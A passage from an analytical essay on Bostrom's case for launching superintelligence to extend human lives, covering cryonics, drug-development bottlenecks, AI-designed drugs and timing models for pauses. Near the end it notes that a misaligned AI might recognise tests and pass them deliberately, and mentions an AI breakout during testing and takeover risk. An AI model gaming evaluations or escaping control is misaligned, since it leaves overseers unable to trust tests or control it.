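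Anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning could still choose cryonics even if it is unlikely to work. A reader in the online discussion of his paper observed that if you replace the chance that AI kills everyone with the chance that cryonics fails, his argument becomes a good one for cryonics, which doesn't involve "possibly murdering everyone in a mad bid for immortality".

The comparison is easy to write down. As before, *N* is the years a person has left without superintelligence, *G* the years of a long life and *s* the chance that a launch brings one. Let *r* be the chance that preservation leads to revival. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, then

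launch now: *s* × *G*

live out a normal life, then be preserved: *N* + *r* × *G*

At equal odds, preservation gives *N* more expected years than a launch, because the person lives out an ordinary life first. With Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years and the doctors' 25 per cent, a launch would need a success rate of about 28 per cent to match it. But 25 per cent is too generous for an actual patient. If there is only an even chance of being preserved well, and another even chance that the storage lasts and someone revives the patient, *r* falls to about 6 per cent, and a launch would need a success rate of just over 9 per cent. Someone who cares only about the expected years of his own life should therefore reject a launch with a 10 per cent chance of survival if he believes the doctors' figure, but narrowly accept it if he applies these discounts.

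*…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* adds that it is odd to expect superintelligence to give us godlike power over biology yet think it couldn't save a well-preserved brain. The argument is persuasive about the technology. Anyone who assigns *G* a high value because they expect astonishing future medicine should raise *r* for the same reason.

#### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom accepts much of this. He thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, and have for decades, and he agrees that progress in cryonics would be a good reason to take longer over superintelligence. But he calls the social obstacles formidable. Hardly anyone signs up, partly because preservation would cut people off from the life and society they know. With so few people signed up, cryonics won't save many of the 170,000 who die each day.

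Uptake is low now, but money might change that. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* argues that a negligible fraction of what investors give the AI companies would do much to test preservation and make it cheap. Using the refusals to support a launch is also awkward. People who turn down a chance of a vastly longer life when it endangers nobody may not want someone to risk their lives for the same chance. That inference isn't safe, though, since many of them may refuse because they think cryonics is a fantasy or don't want to wake up among strangers.

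His other worry is that civilisation may not last long enough. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could devastate people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered, and the danger accumulates with time. Another reader, who opposes launching AI under present conditions, also finds the appeal to cryonics unconvincing, because this reader doubts that small groups of competent people could keep such a project going for many decades without a catastrophe.

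Preserved people are especially exposed to this, because those stored at −196 °C need somebody to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen. If a storage site has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. Chemical fixation may make preserved people less dependent on constant cooling, but a misaligned superintelligence could still destroy them along with the living. Preservation therefore helps only if people use the extra time to make the eventual launch safer.

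## Whether radical life extension needs superintelligence

People who want to hurry doubt that preservation or ordinary medicine will save more than a few of those now alive. They think that only advanced AI can, and their argument has four premises:

1. Ageing is a biological problem that somebody could solve.
2. Human researchers alone will not solve it in time for most people now alive.
3. A superintelligence would solve it.
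4. It would do so quickly.

Premise 1 may well be true, and the slowing rise in life expectancy makes premise 2 plausible, at least for people past middle age. The other two premises are about machines that don't exist yet. Premise 4 matters most for the launch date, because if a superintelligence needed fifty years to cure ageing, the cure would come too late for most of today's adults even if it were launched now.

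### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei makes the most detailed case for speed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can direct laboratory experiments.

Amodei thinks a tiny number of discoveries drives most progress in biology, such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes, and the mRNA technique behind some Covid vaccines. Perhaps one such discovery is made each year, and together they may account for more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years of research would produce 50 to 100 years of progress.

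Amodei thinks a lack of talent limits progress, because the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. But he doubts that even a country of geniuses could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

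The CRISPR example is his best evidence, but it looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because we forget the thousands of other overlooked clues that led nowhere. A cleverer researcher would probably choose better clues to pursue, but would still need experiments to tell which ones were good.

Amodei expects the results to include a human lifespan of about 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers another doubling in a compressed century on trend. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. After that, medicine might reach escape velocity, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. The trend only weakly supports his forecast because, as he acknowledges, most of the twentieth-century gain came from preventing childhood deaths.

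Even so, Amodei's forecast is cautious compared with Kurzweil's. A sceptical book chapter, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress. Amodei only estimates what human biologists would achieve in the next 50 to 100 years and predicts that AI will achieve it sooner. On his account, people could reach radical life extension without AI, but too late for most adults now alive.

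The journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar argument in 2023, based on the number of researchers. She argued that tens of thousands of people do top-level biomedical research, and that AI could add hundreds of millions of researchers better than any of them. Anyone who expects people to cure cancer by 2200 should therefore think there is a good chance of a cure within years of such an AI being built. Piper hoped that faster science would save her grandparents, who were in their nineties, but she still wanted developers to slow down because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high.

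Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American television programme 60 Minutes in April 2025 that AI might end disease within a decade or so. That would come close to ending ageing, since most old people die of disease. But he was expressing a hope and gave no mechanism as detailed as Amodei's.

#### Five million lives a month

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote, in a remark that Merion West quotes, that AI will make us immortal, so "every month we delay its progress costs 5 million ...". The number of deaths is about right, since Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to roughly 5.2 million a month.

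Whether a month's delay costs that many lives depends on how many of the deaths AI would prevent:

lives lost = months by which treatment arrives later × deaths per month × share of deaths that treatment eventually prevents

The number of deaths caused by delaying AI depends on the share of deaths it could eventually prevent. According to OpenAI, cancer, heart disease, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide. If AI eventually prevented all of those deaths and no others, a month's delay would result in about 3.8 million additional deaths. Slow distribution doesn't change this number, because a delay moves the whole roll-out back by the same amount.

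Delaying AI by a month may also delay treatment by less than a month. Researchers can use the time to collect biological data and governments can use it to improve drug trials, so that less work remains when the AI arrives. If treatment came only two weeks later, the number of lives lost to the delay would fall by about another half. Domingos also assumes that the AI works as intended, and launching a misaligned system a month earlier would save nobody.

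### What intelligence can speed up

An AI could help with the early stages of making a drug. It could read everything biologists have published, suggest targets, design a molecule and discard candidates that are likely to fail. It may have much less effect on the later stages, because cells take days or weeks to grow, and animals and people take far longer to age.

The history of drug development gives reason to doubt that medicine will keep pace with scientific knowledge. Ruxandra Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled roughly every nine years since the 1950s, despite major advances in basic science. At that rate, the cost rises 64-fold in 54 years. OpenAI reports that clinical trials now take nearly seven and a half years on average.

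Amodei blames much of this delay on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to find out whether it is worth taking. Strong treatments go faster, as when regulators approved the Covid mRNA vaccines in nine months, though he thinks two months would have been possible. If AI produced drugs that worked as well as those vaccines, each might take about a year from start to finish.

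Statistics partly support him. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients.

Amodei repeated the one-year figure in a later interview, and Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, wrote a rebuttal. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to test it. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and AI may raise that rate. But researchers still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait for the results.

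Her test case is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Researchers can reproduce the disease in rats by removing their ovaries, and results in these rats predict human responses unusually well. About 84 per cent of osteoporosis drugs that reach phase III, the large final trials before approval, pass them, compared with an average of about 58 per cent for all diseases. If good candidates were enough, companies would be rushing to develop osteoporosis drugs, yet only two are in late-stage trials. Broken bones are fairly rare even among people at high risk, so a trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

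Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case of the problem because a trial in healthy middle-aged people would take decades. But a strong drug could show its effect much sooner in the very old. If about 10 per cent of 85-year-olds die each year and a drug halves that rate, then in a one-year trial with 1,000 of them on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, about 50 people in the first group and 100 in the second would die. Such a large difference would hardly ever arise by chance.

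So Amodei could be right about the first proof that a drug works. But halving the risk of death would add only about eight years of life, and a one-year trial in 85-year-olds wouldn't show whether a 40-year-old could safely take the drug for 50 years.

#### Ways around the trials

Researchers can shorten a trial by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure that changes earlier than the outcome they care about. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of ageing may be the most important thing the field needs. Teslo agrees that surrogates help, but getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took twelve years. She blames scattered data, poor incentives to pay for the work and a slow approval process, none of which is a shortage of intelligence.

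Drugs for ageing are also hard to test because old blood samples can show that a measure predicts death, but not that a drug which improves the measure also postpones death. Grey hair, for example, predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't extend life. Researchers have to give people the drug at least once and wait to see whether they live longer.

In a reply to Teslo published by Asimov Press, a reader objects that she describes trials run with today's technology. An AI that did a century of science in a decade might give researchers lab-grown organs or good simulations of the body. The reader points out that the mathematician John von Neumann never discovered a drug, but his work on computers has helped others discover countless drugs. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes better scientists with the same tools. It is weaker for ageing, because nobody could trust a simulation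 of fifty years of ageing until it had correctly predicted what happens to real people, and much of the data for building it would have to come from human trials.

AI could also help run the trials. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a company, Formation Bio, that uses it this way. Teslo expects only small gains, from drafting documents or matching patients to trials, unless governments change the rules. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, an approach any country could copy without AI. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian trial sites start dosing patients about twice as fast as sites in the United States.

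### How long one drug might take

The table gives two illustrative schedules for a single anti-ageing drug, starting on the day a superintelligence begins work. The optimistic one allows a year for human trials and approval, as Amodei does. The cautious one allows eighteen months for design, enough time for a group of mice to live out their lives, and ten years for the main human trial.

| Stage | Optimistic | Cautious |
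|---|---|---|
| Find a target and design the drug | 3 months | 1.5 years |
| Test it in cells and animals | 9 months | 3 years |
| Early human trials | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Main human trial | 6 months | 10 years |
| Approval | 3 months | 1 year |
| Manufacture and distribution | 1 year | 4 years |
| Total | 3 years | 22 years |

Even if the superintelligence designed the drug instantly, the cautious schedule would take 20.5 years. Half of the nineteen-year difference between the schedules comes from the main trial, and a six-month trial is realistic only if regulators accept an early measure of ageing or the drug has a very large effect. The last stage could also take longer than either column allows. Amodei notes that medicines usually reach patients once they exist, but many people still die of curable diseases because they can't pay for treatment.

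Both schedules assume that the drug works. At today's success rate of one in ten, testing twenty independent candidates at once would give a developer about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, but would require twenty times as many volunteers as testing one. If AI raised the rate to one in two, testing four candidates would give a 94 per cent chance. Better design therefore saves time mainly by avoiding failures.

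The best reply to those who emphasise bottlenecks is that even 22 years is quick if the alternative is a cure in 2200. This supports the claim that AI would bring treatments much sooner than people could alone, but many of today's old people would die during a 22-year wait. About a quarter of 70-year-olds die within ten years. If their risk of death doubles every eight years, about 94 per cent of them would live to see a drug that took three years, but only about 30 per cent would live to see one that took 22.

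One drug would also probably leave some kinds of damage unrepaired, but the people it kept alive could wait for the next one.

### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

By October 2026, two drugs that companies credit to AI had reached at least phase III trials. Neither treats ageing, but they show which stages of drug development AI has shortened.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of older people that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico used AI to identify the target protein, which nobody had linked to the disease, and to design the molecule. The company's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports that it took about eighteen months to get from choosing the target to having a candidate ready for preclinical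 testing.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought for $4 billion, is much further along. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, but its target was already familiar. Sotyktu, a rival pill on the market, blocks the same protein.

| | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trials | Phase IIa: 71 patients, 12 weeks | Two phase III trials: 693 and 1,108 patients, 52 and 60 weeks |
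| Main result | Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average; those on placebo lost 20.3 ml | At week 16, 71 and 69 per cent had clear or almost clear skin, against 11 and 13 per cent on placebo |
| Next step | Phase III: 320 patients, 52 weeks | US decision due in early 2027 |

The figures for rentosertib come from Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, which also reports that the scientists behind the first trial wanted larger and longer ones. That is sensible, because the first trial split 71 patients among placebo and several doses, leaving each group small. The new trial will run at 47 centres in China and measure how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September and quotes the lead investigator, who expects approval three to four years after the start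 of phase III if all goes well. Choosing a target and designing a molecule took about a year and a half, and phase III and approval may take twice as long.

The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that it also outperformed apremilast, an older pill on which about 30 per cent of patients reached clear or almost clear skin. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that in a direct comparison, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9 per cent on Sotyktu. Stein Gold, who led the trial, credits the result to how selectively the drug blocks its target and how long the effect lasts. Takeda has applied for approval in the United States and Europe.

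AI's contribution is harder to judge. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) compares zasocitinib with two newer rivals, Icotyde and envudeucitinib, which it doesn't describe as AI-designed. Icotyde completely cleared the skin of up to 32 per cent of patients at week 16, about the same as the 25 and 33 per cent in zasocitinib's two main trials. Envudeucitinib did so in more than 40 per cent, but at week 24. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but these give no sign that AI produced a drug that human chemists couldn't have matched.

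#### A claim about ageing

Insilico has also claimed that rentosertib makes patients biologically younger. Researchers applied six "ageing clocks", computer models that estimate a person's age from proteins in a sample, to data from 42 patients in the first trial. After twelve weeks, all six clocks gave lower ages for patients who had taken the drug. Several independent research groups had built clocks for the comparison, so a flaw in one clock is less likely to explain the result. But the study's first author is the company's founder and chief executive, and the trial was too small and short to show whether anyone lived longer.

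These patients also had a serious lung disease. A drug that eased it might change the proteins in their blood without slowing ageing anywhere else. To find out, researchers would have to test the drug in people without the disease and follow them for years.

### Whether the AI has to be general

Insilico made rentosertib with specialised programs, one for finding targets and another for designing molecules, neither of which could run a company or plan a takeover. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, is similarly narrow. If tools like these are enough to extend life radically, governments could halt the race to superintelligence and still pursue that goal, much as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

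Amodei envisions AI as a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, invents new ways of measuring and directs the experiments. He thinks people who see it as a way to analyse data have misunderstood his argument. Better analysis can't make up for data that nobody has collected. If he is right that a few unexpected discoveries drive most progress, a program that only designs molecules won't make the next one.

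This is a good reason to expect specialised tools to be slower, but not to expect them to fail. Human biologists would still choose the questions, with better tools each year. If trials and approval take up most of the schedule, a virtual biologist also has less of an advantage than Amodei thinks. The objection to fast cures therefore weakens the objection to narrow tools, because the more these bottlenecks matter, the less time would be lost by doing without general AI.

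Specialised tools can also be dangerous. A model as capable with viral genomes as chatbots are with language could help somebody design a virus that could cause a pandemic. Building such a model instead of a superintelligence would reduce the risk of takeover, because it would have no goals of its own. But people could still misuse it, so governments would have to control who could use it.

#### Pointing existing systems at disease

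Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wants to keep general systems but change what companies do with them. Writing in Townhall after the Hugging Face incident, he asks which diseases AI has cured in the two years since Amodei's essay. He cites an estimate that leading developers devote less than 40 per cent of their computing power to putting their systems to use. He wants them to commit at least 75 per cent to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and to stop racing to build self-improving AI. He also wants the US president to direct the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before his term ends. Developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to the mission.

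Moving computing power away from self-improvement could slow the most dangerous work without giving up the benefits of existing systems. But a company could meet the 75 per cent target by selling more chatbot subscriptions. Thayer's deadline is even less convincing. He suggests that computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery, while Teslo's evidence suggests the bottleneck is trials. The president's term ends in January 2029, and even rentosertib, already in phase III, may not be approved by then.

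Curing cancer would save about 600,000 people a year in the United States, by Thayer's count. But it would add only about two years to life expectancy, so it would not be radical life extension. A programme of this kind would have to target ageing itself to achieve what people in a hurry to build superintelligence expect from it.

### Curing ageing first

Some people who fear AI would put longevity research first for another reason. They suspect that many who support a fast launch feel they have nothing to lose, because ageing will kill them anyway. If ageing were cured, those supporters would be risking much longer lives, and they might become more careful.

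The arithmetic supports this, but only if the medical progress is large. Someone who counts only his own expected years will prefer launching to never launching if the chance of success is greater than *N*/*G*. With Bostrom's 1,400 years of long life for *G*, the results are:

| What medicine offers without superintelligence | Expected years left (*N*) | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|---|
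| No change | 40 | 3% |
| Thirty more years | 70 | 5% |
| A 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years | 176 | 13% |
| 700 years | 700 | 50% |
| 1,400 years | 1,400 | Never worthwhile |

Thirty extra years of life would be a huge medical achievement, but would hardly change this person's mind. A modest chance of reaching longevity escape velocity would change it more, so convincing early results might make people more cautious about building superintelligence well before anyone had lived for centuries.

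Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that the fear of death drives the race to build superintelligence. Companies also compete for money and prestige, and a cure for ageing would remove neither motive. Governments and voters have also shown little interest in making ageing research a priority. Nobody knows how hard it is to cure ageing or to align a superintelligence, though some supporters assume that curing ageing is easier.

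Timing is an even greater obstacle. If AGI is only a few years away, ordinary medicine will not achieve radical life extension first, since human trials of a promising drug might take longer than that even if they began today. The plan could work if AGI is decades away or if governments delay it. Longevity research might also help maintain public support for a government delay, because people would have less reason to think they would die from waiting.

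## How much risk the hope of a longer life can justify

If ordinary medicine won't achieve radical life extension before AGI arrives, people now alive have to weigh the risk of launching it against the deaths that would occur while they wait. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. His patient has advanced heart disease and expects to live several more months. The risk of a fatal heart attack is small on any one day but adds up. An operation might kill the patient today, or it might give him many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this is a better comparison than the one some opponents of superintelligence make to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks his life for nothing.

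As the analogy shows, refusing the operation isn't safe. But it exaggerates the urgency, because the heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left by Bostrom's own figures. Someone with 40 years left can usually wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom allows for this, since his patient may also postpone the operation in the hope of a safer method. Whether to operate and when to operate are therefore separate questions with very different answers.

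### Launching now or never

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Let *x* be the catastrophe probability, the chance that the launch kills everyone. As before, people live another 1,400 years on average if it succeeds and another 40 if nobody launches. Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. (This is slightly too low, since people who have reached 30 have already survived the dangers of childhood.) Launching then gives more expected years of life if

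(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 97 per cent.

The limit is much lower if the medicine adds fewer years. If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and launching would be better only if *x* were below 33 per cent. A better life raises both limits. If each year after a successful launch were twice as good as a year now, the limits would rise to 98.6 and 67 per cent.

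The 97 per cent figure means only that, under Bostrom's assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. Some readers took it as a risk that he finds acceptable, but in the online discussion of the paper he called that a highly misleading way to put it.

Even read that way, the figure is a poor guide to action, because it compares launching now with never launching. Few people who favour delay want it to be permanent, and even MIRI does not. Suppose the risk today is 90 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Launching now would give people an average of 140 more years of life, compared with 40 if we never launched. But waiting fifteen years would give them about 800, even after accounting for those who died in the meantime. Comparing only now with never would therefore favour launching now, although that would lose more than four-fifths of the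 years people could have had by waiting.

### When to launch

Bostrom's timing model fixes this. Before a launch, everyone has a constant mortality hazard *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. After a successful one, the hazard is *m*₁, or 1/1,400. The catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). If the rate of safety progress is 10 per cent a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The expected years of life from launching at time *t* are

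*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. *E* is greatest when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The starting risk affects how long people have to wait, but not how much risk they should accept when the wait ends.

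If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. At that level, one more year of research lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during the year and losing an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, which is a loss of about 2 percentage points too. (The small difference between the two is the value of the extra ordinary year.) Above the threshold, the gain from another year of research is larger than the loss, and below it the gain is smaller. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it reaches the threshold after about nine years, by which time a fifth of the people in the model have died.

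A 19 per cent risk is slightly higher than the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette. Under the model, it is worth taking because the potential gain is so large.

The table shows the threshold that the formula implies at different rates of safety progress, and the waits that Bostrom calculated.

| Safety progress per year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
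|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The top row repeats the now-or-never test. If research never makes a launch safer, there is no reason to wait, and the formula gives the same 97 per cent.

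Very slow and very fast progress both shorten the wait. At 1 per cent annual progress and a 50 per cent risk, a year's research lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while the deaths during that year are equivalent to a loss of 1.25 points, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once. At 90 per cent progress, the risk falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent in the first year and to 0.5 per cent in the second. The risk must be very low before launch is justified, but research soon reaches that level, and after that people would die during any further delay for almost no gain in safety. Long waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, where research lowers the risk fast enough to justify waiting but takes years to make it low enough for launch.

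One entry in Bostrom's full table is wrong. It gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent and 1 per cent progress, but a reader who rebuilt the model got 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

#### How much the size of the prize matters

Another reader suspected that the results depended mostly on the assumption of a 1,400-year life, and that assuming a million years would have made an immediate launch optimal in nearly every case. Bostrom admits that he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but replies that his later models would not behave this way. Even the simple timing model doesn't. At 10 per cent progress, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. Once the long life is worth far more than the ordinary one, people do best by maximising their chance of getting it, and making it even longer changes little.

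A small prize does make a difference. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would be about 6 per cent.

The model also assumes that the hazard drops on the day of the launch, although a single anti-ageing drug might take 22 years to reach people on a cautious schedule. Such a delay would greatly reduce the number who benefit, but it would lower the threshold only to 18.3 per cent, because a later launch would still postpone the whole roll-out.

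### What the extra years are worth

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Many people care less about the more distant future, even apart from the chance that they won't live to see it. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, and his middle value is 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. The 1,400 years then count as 33 and the 40 years as 18, which lowers the now-or-never limit from 97 to 44 per cent.

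With a discount rate ρ, the threshold becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*). At 10 per cent safety progress and a starting risk of 50 per cent, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the wait only from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect is much larger when progress is slow, and at 1 per cent progress the advice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

This seems backwards at first, since impatient people might be expected to hurry. But a launch today risks the next few decades, which an impatient person values highly, in order to gain distant centuries, which he doesn't. The effect can reverse if a launch also makes life better straight away, because he then wants the improvement to start soon. These are Bostrom's waits for a 50 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress:

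| Discount rate | Life after a launch is no better | Life after a launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

The reversal doesn't always happen. If life becomes twice as good, the starting risk is 80 per cent and progress is 1 per cent, then as the discount rate rises, the wait still grows from about 22 to 31 years.

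The prospect of a better life after a launch shortens the justified wait only up to a point. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the risk threshold for launching immediately rises from 15 per cent if life afterwards is no better to 25 per cent if it is twice as good and 32 per cent if it is ten times as good. Even if it were infinitely good, the threshold would be 34 per cent, and someone facing a 50 per cent risk should still wait three and a half years. If research is quickly improving the odds of reaching a paradise, its great value is a reason to wait for better odds rather than to accept any risk.

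#### The coin flip

Imagine a coin that doubles the rest of your life if it lands heads and kills you at once if it lands tails. It leaves your expected years unchanged, yet few people would flip it. Bostrom uses this example to show that people value each extra year less as they have more of them. He models the value of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years as

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where a higher γ means more caution. Health economists' estimates lead him to a middle value of 0.26.

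With these preferences, a life twice as long is worth only 1.67 times as much, so the person would refuse to risk death on a fair coin toss for a doubled lifespan, but would accept once the chance of surviving exceeded 60 per cent. At 0.35, the most cautious value Bostrom tries, the threshold rises to 64 per cent. Many people would surely want better odds than that. Bostrom tests only mild risk aversion, yet he concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results.

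Someone who insisted on a 90 per cent chance of surviving the coin flip would have a γ of about 0.85. For that person, the now-or-never limit falls from 97 to about 42 per cent, without any discounting. At Bostrom's middle value of γ, it falls only to 93 per cent. The health economists' estimates may well be right about ordinary lifespans, but extending the same curve to 1,400 years is a guess, because nobody has lived for centuries.

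Bostrom's combined model uses the 3 per cent discount rate, a life twice as good and the middle value of γ. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best choice in this model is to wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of about 21 per cent, so the adjustments nearly cancel out. This is partly luck, because someone who discounts the future but doesn't expect a much better life would wait considerably longer.

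### Pausing once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not proceed at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore splits the wait in two. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI that they could deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of Phase 2, a "safety windfall", because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities to help them. He expects progress to slow after that, as the easy discoveries run out.

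The next table shows one version of his schedule and how it would change a risk that stood at 50 per cent when the pause began.

| Part of the pause | Safety progress per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

If AGI were available now, Bostrom's best pause on this schedule would be 3.6 months for a 5 per cent risk, 1.3 years for a risk of 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent or more. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the pauses are short because Bostrom assumes that research will soon slow down. Someone who expected the burst of fast progress to last five years would get a much longer pause from the same mathematics. Someone who starts at a 50 per cent risk and pauses for 1.3 years still launches with a 26 per cent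 chance of killing everyone.

The schedule also gives a reason to hurry through Phase 1. Suppose AGI is ten years away, safety improves by 5 per cent a year until then, and the risk starts at 50 per cent. If developers could skip those ten years, their best choice under the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The risk at launch would be 26 per cent instead of 16, but superintelligence would arrive a decade sooner. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launch.

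The case for pausing late, once a system has been built, is plausible. Engineers learn more by studying a machine than by guessing about it, and a year of testing a finished system may well be as useful as several years of preparing for it. The case for moving fast until the pause is weaker, because it assumes that researchers would learn just as much during the pause if they reached it ten years early. Researchers who had skipped a decade of work on weaker systems might not know what to look for in a strong one.

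The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so studying the system beforehand is perfectly safe. But the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, and if a superintelligence could break out in the same way, part of the danger would come before launch. Competition also makes pausing harder. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it would lose its lead if it paused for 1.3 years and its rivals did not. He lists many other ways a pause could fail, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

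#### Letting tests decide

A fixed date makes little sense if developers can learn how dangerous their system is before then. In another version of the model, nobody knows the risk at the start of the pause. It is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Developers run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

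By the time of the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64 per cent. Bostrom then calculates that the best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and to keep waiting after failures. On the schedule in the table, a system whose true initial risk was 1 per cent is launched after 1.4 years on average, and one whose true initial risk was 99 per cent after 8.9 years.

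Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward, depending on the rate of progress. On that schedule, Bostrom finds that testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. If progress in the five middle years is 10 per cent a year instead of 5, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years, at a slightly higher average risk. Without tests, developers have to treat every system as moderately dangerous, so they hold back some that are safe.

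All this depends on the tests being reliable. In the model, a very dangerous system nearly always fails them. But a misaligned system that recognised it was being tested, as today's models sometimes do, would have a strong incentive to pass. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a run of passes might provide no reassurance. Bostrom also stresses that decision-makers must be willing to change their plans in response to the results.

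#### If the death rate changes first

Better medicine makes waiting less risky. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, five years from now, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent even without AGI. They could then postpone a launch for 50 years with less risk of death than ten years of waiting would involve today, because five years at the present risk plus 45 years at a tenth of it equals 9.5 years' worth of present risk.

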